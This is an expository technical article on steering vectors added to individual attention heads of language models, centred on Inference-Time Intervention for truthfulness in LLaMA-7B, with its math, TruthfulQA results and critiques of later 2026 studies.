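# Steering vectors for individual attention heads in large language models

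## Attention heads, the residual stream and steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activations while the model produces text, to shift its behaviour, for instance towards truthful answers or away from agreeing with whatever the user says. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between its input and its prediction of the next word. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it needs no retraining, and removing the vector restores the original model. It requires access to the activations, which most commercial interfaces do not provide.

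Most steering methods add a single vector to the residual stream, the running total that carries information about each token from one layer of the model to the next. *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI; Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) instead adds vectors to the output of individual attention heads, the parallel units inside each layer that gather information from other tokens, before that output reaches the residual stream. To make LLaMA-7B's answers more truthful, ITI gives each of 48 selected heads its own vector.

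### One token in one layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In LLaMA-7B, this vector has 4,096 numbers and is the start of the token's residual stream. Each of the model's 32 layers in turn computes a vector from the stream and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into probabilities for the next token.

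The first half of a layer is attention. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. For every token, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. This weighted average is the head output, written *a*. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, sets the length of *a* to the width of the model divided by the number of heads. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists a width of 4,096 and 32 heads for the 7B model, so each head outputs 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers.

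A vector of 128 numbers does not fit into a stream of 4,096. The output projection, a matrix that the model learns in training, closes the gap. In the original formula the layer lays all 32 head outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the same product as a sum, by cutting the matrix into one slice per head. Each slice, written W_O, turns its own head's 128 numbers into 4,096. The whole layer is then:

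x′ = x + W_O⁽¹⁾a⁽¹⁾ + W_O⁽²⁾a⁽²⁾ + … + W_O⁽³²⁾a⁽³²⁾

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Here x is the token's residual stream on entering the layer, the numbers in brackets index the heads, and x″ is what the next layer receives. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The equations omit a step in which LLaMA rescales the input to the attention and to the MLP. Li and colleagues print a shorter version that also omits the MLP, since their intervention comes before it.

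The heads in a layer work in parallel, and the layer sums their contributions. No head takes another's output as input, so a researcher can change one head's output without changing the other 31 in that layer. Only the MLP and the later layers receive a different input. The change still enters the residual stream through that head's slice of the output projection, so it is fair to ask whether steering heads does anything more than steering the residual stream directly.

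Many newer models use grouped-query attention, which Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues proposed in *GQA* (2023) to save memory. The heads in a group share their keys and values, but each head keeps its own query and its own output, as the equations in *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) show. Each head can therefore still have its own steering vector. Zhan, Liu and colleagues steered heads in *REAL* (2025) in both Llama-7B, which uses standard attention, and Qwen2.5-7B, which uses grouped-query attention.

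### Finding a direction: probes and differences of means

Steering requires a direction that corresponds to the property one wants to increase or decrease. Researchers usually look for this direction by running the model on two sets of examples, one with the property and one without, and recording the activations at a fixed place in the model. Two simple methods can then turn these activations into a direction.

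One is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and classifies the input by the total. For a head output a, Li and colleagues use the form sigmoid(θ · a), where θ is a vector of 128 weights and the sigmoid function converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. The probe labels an input "truthful" if the total is above zero and "false" if it is below. Its accuracy on examples not used in training roughly indicates how strongly the head's output is related to the property. When the two classes are equally common, an uninformative probe scores about 50%.

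The other method, difference of means, takes the average activation over the examples with the property and subtracts the average over the examples without it. It involves no training.

The probe direction and the difference of means can disagree. Suppose each head output had two numbers instead of 128, and three truthful answers gave (−2, 1), (2, 1) and (6, 1), while three false answers gave (−6, −1), (−2, −1) and (2, −1). The second number alone sorts all six correctly, so a good probe's direction is close to (0, 1). The first number doesn't reliably classify a single answer, because −2 and 2 occur in both sets, but its average differs a good deal between them. The truthful mean is (2, 1) and the false mean is (−2, −1), so the difference of means is (4, 2), which points mostly along the first number. This direction classifies worse than the probe's, getting two of the six answers wrong.

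For steering, the difference of means works better in this example than the probe's direction. Adding the difference of means, (4, 2), moves the three false outputs exactly onto the three truthful ones. Adding (0, 2), a step in the probe's direction, puts all three on the truthful side of the probe's boundary, but one lands at (−6, 1), where no truthful answer in the set lies. This happens because the probe's direction is chosen to separate the two sets, while the difference of means is the average shift from one to the other. Real activations are less tidy, so the example doesn't show which direction steers a real model better, but it does show why experimenters try both.

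It also shows a weakness of the difference of means. Suppose the first number tracked answer length and the truthful answers in the set happened to be longer. The vector (4, 2) would then push the model towards long answers as well as truthful ones. Any such off-target difference between the two sets becomes part of the vector, so the main defence is to choose example pairs that differ as little as possible apart from the property itself.

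### Steering the residual stream

The standard recipe applies the difference of means to the residual stream at one layer. With μ₊ and μ₋ for the average streams over the two sets of prompts, and α for the steering strength, the model replaces x at that layer by

x + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

for each token that it generates. A negative α pushes the other way.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes an early, simpler version called activation addition, which uses one pair of prompts and no averaging. It runs the model on, for example, "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, multiplies the difference by a coefficient, and adds the result to the stream at only the first positions of the user's prompt. The change affects later tokens indirectly, because they attend to the altered ones. This gave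 quite strong control of topic. With a wedding vector added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. But the two prompts in a single pair differ in many incidental ways, and the paper includes examples of vectors that failed.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reduces the noise by averaging over many pairs of prompts, usually hundreds. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one has the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other has the letter of the answer that does not. The vector is the mean difference in the residual stream at that letter, the only token that differs. This cancels the topic and wording of the question. However, the activations for "A" and "B" always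 form separate clusters, so the letter cancels only if the answer that shows the behaviour is "A" about as often as it is "B".

They then added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, in chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, for seven behaviours that included sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification). When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the 7B model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. On held-out multiple-choice questions, steering the 13B model towards corrigibility raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and steering it away lowered the probability to 0.45. Steering worked less well for sycophancy. The same test gave 0.63 without steering, 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added,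 so steering towards sycophancy slightly lowered the score.

The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer, and in the 7B model it peaked around layer 13 of 32. Panickssery and colleagues found this by trying every layer with the same multiplier. They note that the residual stream tends to grow in size from layer to layer, so the best multiplier may differ between layers and a constant one could skew the search. Larger multipliers made the text visibly worse, which they attributed to adding the vector at every token. They suggested that adding it to fewer tokens, or somewhere other than the residual stream, might allow more targeted effects.

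### What the experiments measure

Experimenters measure much the same three things whether they add a vector to the residual stream or to a head: how much the target behaviour changed, how the quality of the text changed, and whether the model lost general ability.

The first of these depends on the behaviour. For multiple-choice questions, one can read off the probability of the relevant answer. For free text, a second language model usually acts as judge. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers for the behaviour from 1 to 10. Izawa and colleagues, who steer personas such as "evil" or "humorous", had GPT-4.1-mini score the trait from 0 to 100. These ratings depend on how the judge's instructions are worded, so scores from different papers are not on a common scale.

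The traditional measure of text quality is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. Lower values mean that the text is more predictable to the scoring model, which is taken as a sign of fluency. Experimenters generate text with the steered model and score it with an unsteered one. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, away from toxic language, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but the text became noticeably less fluent, with perplexity rising from 8.9 to 13.8. Perplexity can also be low for bad text, because a model stuck repeating one sentence produces very predictable text. An alternative is a judge's coherence score, which in Izawa and colleagues'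 version covers clarity, confusion and made-up content on a scale from 0 to 100.

Researchers most often measure general ability with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the sciences, humanities and social sciences. A vector for sycophancy, for example, should not change a model's knowledge of chemistry. Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions from each subject, reduced each question to two answer options and measured the average probability of the correct one. The 13B model scored 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which they describe as no significant effect. That description is a little generous, because guessing between two options scores 0.50, so the worst result, a drop to 0.57 when they subtracted the hallucination vector, removes nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.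 Subtracting a vector lowered the score for six of the seven behaviours, though with 570 questions some of the smaller drops may be noise.

A flat MMLU score is also weaker evidence of harmless steering than it looks. Izawa and colleagues steered the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at increasing strengths and tracked all of these measures. For five of their six personas, MMLU stayed within 0.5% of its starting value even at strengths where the judge found the text incoherent. Perplexity did not reliably predict this loss of coherence either. MMLU may have stayed flat because a multiple-choice answer takes only about one token, while errors in a long reply can compound. Papers that report only MMLU may therefore have missed most of the damage.

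All three measures depend on α. Up to a point, a stronger vector produces more of the behaviour but worse text, so changing α can make almost any method look more effective or less damaging. If one method scores higher on behaviour and another on coherence, each tested at a single strength, the result may reflect only the strengths the experimenters chose. A fair comparison between heads and the residual stream has to test each method over a range of strengths and compare how much of the behaviour each produces at the same loss of quality.

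## Inference-time intervention: truthfulness vectors for 48 heads of LLaMA-7B

A language model can get a question wrong in one context and right in another, which suggested to Li and colleagues that a model may hold the right answer internally and still fail to produce it. They measured this gap in LLaMA-7B by comparing how often the model's own answers were true with how accurately a linear probe could tell true answers from false ones from the model's activations. They reported a gap of about 40 percentage points. Two figures they report elsewhere imply a wider gap, as their best probe reached 83.3% accuracy and the model's own answers were true 31.6% of the time.

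The two numbers come from tasks of different difficulty, so the gap is hard to interpret. A probe only has to classify finished answers as true or false, and would get about half of them right by guessing, while the model has to write the answer itself. The gap doesn't mean that LLaMA-7B could have answered another 40% of the questions correctly, but it does suggest that the activations contain information about truth that the answers don't reflect. ITI is meant to make the answers reflect more of this information by shifting the activations towards the "true" side while the model writes.

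### TruthfulQA

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. Its 817 questions span 38 categories, including conspiracies, superstitions and logical falsehoods, and most invite a popular misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, unsteered LLaMA-7B replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. Li and colleagues stress that avoiding common misconceptions is only one aspect of truthfulness.

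TruthfulQA has two tracks. In the generation track, the model writes an answer, and two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judge whether it is true and whether it is informative. The main score is the product of the two percentages. If the score measured only truthfulness, a model could get 100% by declining every question. The standard prompt makes declining easy because it includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, along with an example of that reply. Li and colleagues also rated answers by hand without knowing which came from the steered model. The automatic judges slightly overrated truthfulness and underrated informativeness, but did not seem biased toward either the steered or the unsteered model.

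In the multiple-choice track, the experimenter computes the probability that the model assigns to each candidate answer, without having it generate any text. A question counts as correct if a truthful answer has the highest probability.

### The algorithm

TruthfulQA lists an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers to each question. Pairing each answer with its question gives 5,918 examples labeled true or false. Li and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on each pair and recorded the output *a* of each of the 1,024 heads at the last token, the only position from which a head can attend to the whole question and answer.

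They then trained one linear probe per head on four fifths of the examples and measured its accuracy on the remaining fifth. Many heads scored no better than chance. The best, head 18 in layer 14, reached 83.3%. They give chance as 50%, but because false answers outnumber true ones, a probe that always predicted "false" would get about 56%. The accurate heads were mostly in the early and middle layers, and only a few stood out in each layer. True and false answers overlapped heavily even in the best head. A second probe, restricted to directions perpendicular to the first, also beat chance, so a single direction doesn't capture all the information about truth in a head's output, though ITI uses only one per head.

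The next step is to rank the heads by probe accuracy and keep the top K. Each of these gets a unit direction θ, which can be the probe's own direction or the difference of means, and a number σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ. While the model generates an answer, ITI replaces the output of each selected head by

a + ασθ

at every new token. In the notation of the previous section, the attention half of a layer becomes

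x′ = x + Σ W_O⁽ʰ⁾(a⁽ʰ⁾ + ασ⁽ʰ⁾θ⁽ʰ⁾)

where the sum runs over the 32 heads in the layer and θ⁽ʰ⁾ is zero for heads outside the top K. All selected heads share the same α, but each has its own σ and θ. The added vectors do not depend on the question or the token, which is why one can also store them permanently in the model as a bias term.

### How large is a shift of 15 standard deviations?

ITI multiplies αθ by σ so that the shift is proportional to how much each head's output normally varies in the direction θ. Heads differ in this variation, so without σ the same α could be a small change for one head and a very large one for another.

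It also means that the same α can produce steps of different lengths in different directions. In the previous section's example, the six two-number outputs have a standard deviation of 1 along the probe's direction and about 3.7 along the difference of means. With the same α, a step along the difference of means would be almost four times as long as one along the probe's direction.

Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15, so they steered just under 5% of the heads and moved each one's output by 15 standard deviations (15σ) along θ. This shift is more than seven times the distance d between the average true output and the average false output along θ. With two groups of equal size, each average lies d/2 from the overall average, which contributes (d/2)² to the variance σ², so d is at most 2σ. The slight excess of false answers barely changes this limit. For the best head, the shift is probably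 closer to eleven times d, because an accuracy of 83.3% corresponds to averages about 1.4σ apart if both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

ITI pushes each selected head's output far past its typical value for true answers, to values the head would hardly ever produce by itself. Li and colleagues found the model surprisingly robust to such large shifts. When they moved the selected heads by 20 standard deviations in random directions, the main TruthfulQA score went from 30.5% to 31.2% and the model's predictions on ordinary text barely changed. They infer that shifting a single head does little harm to fluency or knowledge, while coordinated shifts to many heads can change the model's behaviour. Part of the robustness may arise because a head's output can vary much less along a random direction than along the difference of means, which would make 20 standard deviations a shorter step.

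The values of K and α came from a search, and the paper offers no theoretical argument for them. The search used 5% of the questions to find heads and directions and another 5% for validation, 81 questions in all, and averaged the results over five random seeds. As the intervention got stronger, the main score rose and then fell. Some of the later results cover the whole benchmark, including these 81 questions, so a little information from the test leaked into the settings.

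### Results on TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues report results under two protocols. In the first, every method can learn from only 5% of the questions, about 41, because few-shot prompting puts solved examples in the prompt, which can't fit many more. The second is two-fold cross-validation, in which they find heads and directions on half of the questions, test on the other half, and then swap the halves. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups fine-tuned to follow instructions. Scores are percentages except in the last two columns.

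| Model and method | Learns from | True × informative | True | Multiple choice | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 2.16 | 0 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 5% | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| + few-shot prompting | 5% | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 | – | – |
| + ITI | 5% | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| + few-shot prompting and ITI | 5% | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 | – | – |
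| Alpaca | none | 32.5 | 32.7 | 27.8 | 2.56 | 0 |
| + ITI | half | 65.1 | 66.6 | 31.9 | 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | none | 51.5 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 2.63 | 0 |
| + ITI | half | 74.0 | 88.6 | 38.9 | 3.36 | 1.41 |

With 5% of the questions, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's main score by 13 points. Few-shot prompting raised it by 19. The two methods produced almost the same share of true answers (49.1% for ITI and 49.5% for few-shot prompting), but fewer of ITI's answers were informative. Dividing the main score by the share of true answers gives about 89% informative for ITI, 100% for few-shot prompting and 97% for the unsteered model. Adding ITI to few-shot prompting gained another two points. Putting about 40 solved examples in the prompt therefore gives most of the benefit without changing the activations, but it makes the prompt much longer.

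In this setting, ITI raised multiple-choice accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%, while few-shot prompting raised it to 32.5%. ITI changed what LLaMA-7B wrote much more than it changed which listed answer the model assigned the highest probability. Multiple-choice gains were larger when half of the questions were available for finding heads and directions, at four to six points for Alpaca and Vicuna.

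The largest improvement was on Alpaca, whose main score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. This is the 2023 paper's headline result, and it comes from the more generous protocol. The gains were spread broadly across categories. Adding more training questions soon stopped improving truthfulness. For the best head, the direction found with few questions was already close to the one found with all of them.

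The last two columns measure side effects on ordinary web text. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so LLaMA-7B's rise from 2.16 to 2.48 means its perplexity rose from about 8.7 to 11.9. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the steered model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's, and is zero when nothing changed. Vicuna's perplexity roughly doubled, from 13.9 to 28.8, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' description of the increases as relatively low. Vicuna also had the highest share of true answers, 88.6%, and lost more informativeness than Alpaca.

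### What the new true answers look like

A higher α produced more true answers but also more replies of "I have no comment". Li and colleagues regard this as a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, and think users should choose the balance by adjusting α.

LLaMA-7B's published answers with and without steering show that outright refusals are only one way to gain points. Some answers improved. With ITI, the model's reply about walking under a ladder changed from bad luck to nothing happening, and its reply about cold weather no longer denied global warming. In the superstition category, eight of 22 answers went from false to true and none went from true to false.

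Other categories look less impressive. One has 23 questions that describe a person and give a first name shared with someone more famous, such as a venture capitalist called Steve. Eight of these answers changed from false to true, but none contains the right name. Two decline to answer, one is just the word "Jennifer", and the other five state facts about the wrong person, such as that Steve Jobs co-founded Apple. Such facts count as true even though they don't answer the question. In these cases ITI made the model less likely to assert something false, but no better at finding the answer. That may be useful, but it falls short of the original aim of getting a model to express what it already knows.

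The size of the gain on LLaMA-7B is also somewhat uncertain. The paper's comparison of directions, which uses two-fold cross-validation, gives 45.1% true answers, but the printed answer listing, from a single random seed, gives 54.5% true and 93.3% informative answers. Li and colleagues describe the results as quite stable across seeds, but their table lists a standard deviation of 0.0495 for ITI's main score over five runs, without a unit. If this is a fraction, it means about five percentage points. A value of 0.05 percentage points seems unlikely, since one question out of 817 is worth 0.12 points and the five runs would have needed almost identical scores.

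### Transfer to other questions

A vector found on TruthfulQA might only improve answers on that benchmark, for example by making the model treat questions as tricks. To check, Li and colleagues applied the same heads, directions and settings to three other question sets without further tuning. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google searches), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

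This is decent evidence that the vectors do no harm outside TruthfulQA, and some evidence that they help. But all three tests measure only which answer the model assigns a higher probability. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, GPT-4 wrote one plausible false answer per question, and the model scored a point if it gave the true answer a higher probability. LLaMA-7B's 46.6% on Natural Questions was therefore below the 50% expected from guessing, and steering raised it to just above 50%. The paper suggests that MMLU may have gained more than TriviaQA because its questions and answers resemble TruthfulQA's. It does not test whether the model's written answers become more truthful outside TruthfulQA, and it names wider testing, ideally in real conversations, as the most important next step.

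### Which direction to add, and to which parts

Two further experiments on LLaMA-7B tested design choices in the method, both using two-fold cross-validation. One kept the selection of heads and varied the direction, while the other varied which parts of the head outputs to change. Each row uses the α that worked best for it.

| Intervention | α | True × informative | True | Multiple choice | Cross-entropy | KL |
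|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 2.16 | 0 |
| Top heads, random direction | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Top heads, CCS direction | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 26.2 | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Top heads, probe direction | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 27.0 | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Top heads, difference of means | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| All heads | 5 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 28.3 | 2.19 | 0.08 |
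| Single coordinates | 15 | 39.2 | 55.3 | 28.7 | 4.01 | 1.95 |

CCS (contrast-consistent search) looks for a direction without labels, using only the fact that two answers to the same question contradict each other. This separates the answers but doesn't show which side is true, so Li and colleagues used labels to decide. CCS and the probe's direction each gained only three to four points. The difference of means, which ITI uses everywhere else, gained almost 12. It also changed the model more, with a KL of 0.27 against 0.06, but the search over α included stronger interventions along the probe's direction, and these did not do better. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text.

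That conclusion also raises a doubt about the choice of heads. ITI ranks heads by probe accuracy, which measures how well a probe can read truth from a head's output. If the best direction for reading truth is a poor one for steering, the heads with the highest probe accuracy may also be poor choices for steering. Steering 48 randomly chosen heads with the difference of means and comparing them with the top 48 would test this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

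Earlier methods for editing activations changed the residual stream after the MLP. Li and colleagues argued that steering individual heads should interfere less with the rest of the model, because only some heads seem related to truth and the others can be left alone.

To test whether selecting heads helps, *Inference-Time Intervention* compared steering the top 48 heads with two alternatives. The first steered all 1,024 heads. The second selected individual numbers from the heads' outputs instead of whole heads. It trained a single probe on all the head outputs joined end to end, then steered the numbers with the largest probe weights. To match ITI, it changed 48 × 128 = 6,144 numbers. The probe's accuracy was 84.4%, only slightly better than that of the best single head.

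Steering selected whole heads gave the best main score, 42.3%, compared with 39.2% for single coordinates and 35.4% for all heads. Steering all heads worked best at a weak α of 5, which gave a small gain with almost no side effects. Steering single coordinates gave the most true answers of any method in the table, 55.3%, but only about 71% of answers were informative, and perplexity on web text rose from about 9 to 55. Steering whole heads rather than single coordinates therefore seems to limit the side effects. The 3.1-point difference in main score between these two methods is less than one standard deviation if the reported 0.0495 is a fraction, but the difference in side effects is much too large to be explained by such variation. On multiple choice, all three methods had accuracies between 28.3% and 28.8%.

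All three are ways of choosing among head outputs. None adds a vector to the residual stream, and the paper and its appendices report no experiment that does. The 2023 results therefore show that steering a few heads works better than steering all of them, but they don't show whether it works better than adding a single well-chosen vector to the residual stream.

### Later tests of the method

LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and Vicuna date from early 2023. Three papers from 2026 give some indication of how well ITI's method works on somewhat newer models when the task is to tell true from false or choose an answer.

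In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether vectors built from multiple-choice prompts change the model's judgement or just its preference for a letter. They used NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. The prompts used to build the vectors always listed taboo as A, normal as B and expected as C. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector meant to promote "expected" should now favour whichever letter stands for "expected" if it has captured the meaning, but should still favour C if it has captured the letter.

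This version of ITI follows the original closely. It trains a probe on each head's output at the last token of the prompt, ranks the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out data, and adds a normalised difference of means to the top-ranked heads. It considers heads at four depths in the model, and chooses the number of heads (8 to 48) and the strength (5 to 20) by how much they help on held-out questions with the original letters.

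In Llama-3.1-8B, the best intervention the search found, on eight heads, gave no gain. Yet a probe on the model's best head separated the two labels with 78.5% accuracy, about five points below the best head in the 2023 experiment. This result clearly illustrates the doubt about ranking heads by probe accuracy, since the information was easy to read from the heads but adding vectors there did not change the answers in the intended direction. One failure on one dataset doesn't show that such rankings are useless, and the same procedure found effective settings for Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

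In those three models, however, the vectors mostly promoted particular answer letters, regardless of which labels the letters stood for. Gao and colleagues measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the answer it should promote relative to the one it should suppress, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. With the original letters, the average rise was 7.54. Under the five other assignments of letters to labels, the originally promoted letter still gained between 6.26 and 7.34. The effect on the intended label ranged from −3.05 to 1.71 and was positive in only two of the five. In the worst case, with normal as A, expected as B and taboo as C, steering moved the models away from the intended label.

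Residual-stream vectors built with contrastive activation addition did the same on NormBank, so the problem isn't specific to heads. The letter is an off-target difference between the two sets of examples, because the correct letter changes whenever the correct label does. When Gao and colleagues computed the residual-stream vector from a token before the question and the options, the effect on the letter almost disappeared, but so did the effect on the intended label. On a different dataset of social judgements, the residual-stream vectors did follow the meaning, but the head-level version was only tested on NormBank. The original ITI avoids this specific error because its training pairs contain full answers and no letters. The experiment is still a reason for caution about treating multiple-choice gains as evidence that steering has changed a model's judgement.

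Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) used ITI as a baseline in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, testing it on seven multiple-choice benchmarks and three models of about 7 billion parameters (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat). ITI did not raise accuracy appreciably over ordinary few-shot prompting in any of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The difference was negligible on the reading test RACE, but ITI lowered accuracy by six to seven points on CommonsenseQA and by 15 to 22 points on a set of mathematics questions.

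These numbers deserve little weight for two reasons. First, the baseline leaves out ITI's σ, so every selected head moves by the same distance however much its output normally varies, and the baseline's description omits the intervention strength and the number of heads. Second, ITI's accuracy is the same percentage of the few-shot accuracy in all three models on each benchmark: 61.4% on the mathematics questions, 91.6% on HellaSwag (a test of everyday reasoning), and 96.2% on MMLU. Separate measurements on three models would be very unlikely to agree this closely on three benchmarks.

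Miao and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 960 heads of DeepSeek-7B-Chat to predict how far the model's probability for an answer was from the ideal (one for the correct option, zero for the rest). The best head explained only 8.5% of the variance, and it took 526 heads to reach 80% of the total signal. The top 48 held 15.8%, about three times their share of the heads, but most of the signal was elsewhere. This is a harder target than ITI's because it covers only errors in the model's own probabilities. Still, if information about correctness in general is spread this thinly, steering 48 heads may work better for common misconceptions than for knowledge questions.

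CORAL applies a probe to the residual stream and uses the result to correct the model's answer probabilities directly. Because it adds no steering vector, it doesn't settle whether heads or the residual stream are the better place to steer.

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) scored heads by probe accuracy, as ITI does, and tested whether the scores persist after a model is fine-tuned. A head's "Truth Score" is the accuracy of a probe that separates true from hallucinated answers to a question about a given text or image. Vicuna-7B's scores correlated strongly with those of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which add image understanding to it, as did Qwen2.5's with those of its multimodal descendants. Within these families the correlations were roughly 0.77 to 0.98 when the data were comparable across models. With different datasets for the text and image models,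 Vicuna and its descendants still correlated at 0.51 to 0.64, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B. This is probably because fine-tuning barely changes the attention weights. If the result holds generally, one could rank heads once in a base model and reuse the ranking in its descendants.

Choi and colleagues tried such reuse with their own method, TruthProbe, which uses no steering vectors. ITI adds the same vector to a head's output whatever that output is, while TruthProbe multiplies the output by 1 + λS, where S is the head's normalised score and λ is a strength. In most of their language and captioning tests, S is the head's score minus the layer average, so the outputs of heads above the average are scaled up and the others are scaled down. On HaluEval, where a model has to tell factual answers from hallucinated ones, scores from LLaMA-2-7B raised Vicuna-7B's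 accuracy from 38.9% to 48.5%. The gain is large, but the starting accuracy was poor, since the test draws factual and hallucinated answers at random and guessing should score about 50%. In image captioning, scores from Vicuna-7B cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object from 23.0% to 17.4%.

It is also unclear whether these scores describe individual heads. According to their appendix, Choi and colleagues read the activations after the output projection (ITI reads them before it) and then split the result into head-sized pieces. The projection sums the contributions of all the layer's heads, so each 128-number piece mixes them together. The fine-tuned models may therefore have inherited a pattern across parts of the residual stream rather than one tied to particular heads.

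## How adding vectors to heads differs from adding one to the residual stream

The output projection mixes ITI's steering vectors in the same way as it mixes the heads in Choi and colleagues' scores. It combines them into one vector per layer before they reach the residual stream, so nothing later in the model depends on which head each part came from. When the vectors don't vary with the input, steering heads is therefore one way to construct a residual-stream vector, and if it works better than other ways, the reason must be how it constructs that vector.

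### Head vectors merge into one vector per layer

Each head's slice of the output projection is a linear map, so W_O(a + v) = W_O a + W_O v for any vector v. Applying this to every head in ITI's formula gives

x′ = x + Σ W_O⁽ʰ⁾a⁽ʰ⁾ + b, with b = α Σ W_O⁽ʰ⁾σ⁽ʰ⁾θ⁽ʰ⁾

The first sum is what the layer computes without steering. The second, b, is a vector of 4,096 numbers that doesn't depend on the token. Whether ITI steers one head in a layer or all 32, it in effect adds a single constant vector between the attention and the MLP. Li and colleagues stored b as the output projection's bias, a constant that the projection adds to its result, and published a version of LLaMA-2-7B edited this way. The edited model needs almost no extra computation. It differs slightly from the original procedure, which steers only as the model generates each new token, because a bias acts on every token, including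 those in the prompt.

Conversely, any vector r added to the stream can be reproduced by adding vectors to the heads, provided the full output projection is invertible. The projection is a square matrix because the 32 head outputs together have as many numbers as the stream. To add r to the stream, one can multiply r by the inverse, cut the result into 32 pieces of 128 numbers and add each piece to its head. A trained matrix may be close to non-invertible, in which case some choices of r would require very large head vectors.

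A single head's 128 numbers can produce only vectors in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has 4,096. If r points in a random direction, the closest direction one head can produce typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.18 with r, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Constant vectors added to a few heads can therefore reproduce only some residual vectors, although a single residual vector can reproduce the effect of any constant head vectors in that layer.

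The equivalence holds only if both vectors are added at the same point. Residual-stream methods often add their vector after a layer's MLP, so the MLP in that layer never processes it. An experiment that compares ITI with such a method therefore also compares two insertion points.

Gemma models break the exact equivalence because they normalise the attention output before adding it to the stream:

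x′ = x + Norm(Σ W_O⁽ʰ⁾a⁽ʰ⁾ + b)

The head vectors still merge into a single b, but the normalisation divides by a size that varies from token to token, so no constant vector added to the stream has the same effect. The normalisation also limits the steering strength, because once b is much larger than the heads' own contribution, raising α further barely changes the size of the result and mostly shrinks what the heads contribute. Methods that compute a new vector for each input are also not equivalent to adding a constant vector to the stream.

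### What the choice of heads changes

Write δ⁽ʰ⁾ for the difference of means of head h, and d⁽ʰ⁾ for its length. Averages pass unchanged through a linear map, so the difference of means of the whole attention output is Σ W_O⁽ʰ⁾δ⁽ʰ⁾, summed over all 32 heads. Adding this vector to the stream is the same as steering every head in the layer by its own δ. ITI's direction θ is δ divided by d, so its vector for the layer is

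b = Σ (ασ⁽ʰ⁾/d⁽ʰ⁾) W_O⁽ʰ⁾δ⁽ʰ⁾, summed over the selected heads only

The two vectors combine the same components with different weights. ITI gives the unselected heads a weight of zero and each selected head a weight of ασ/d.

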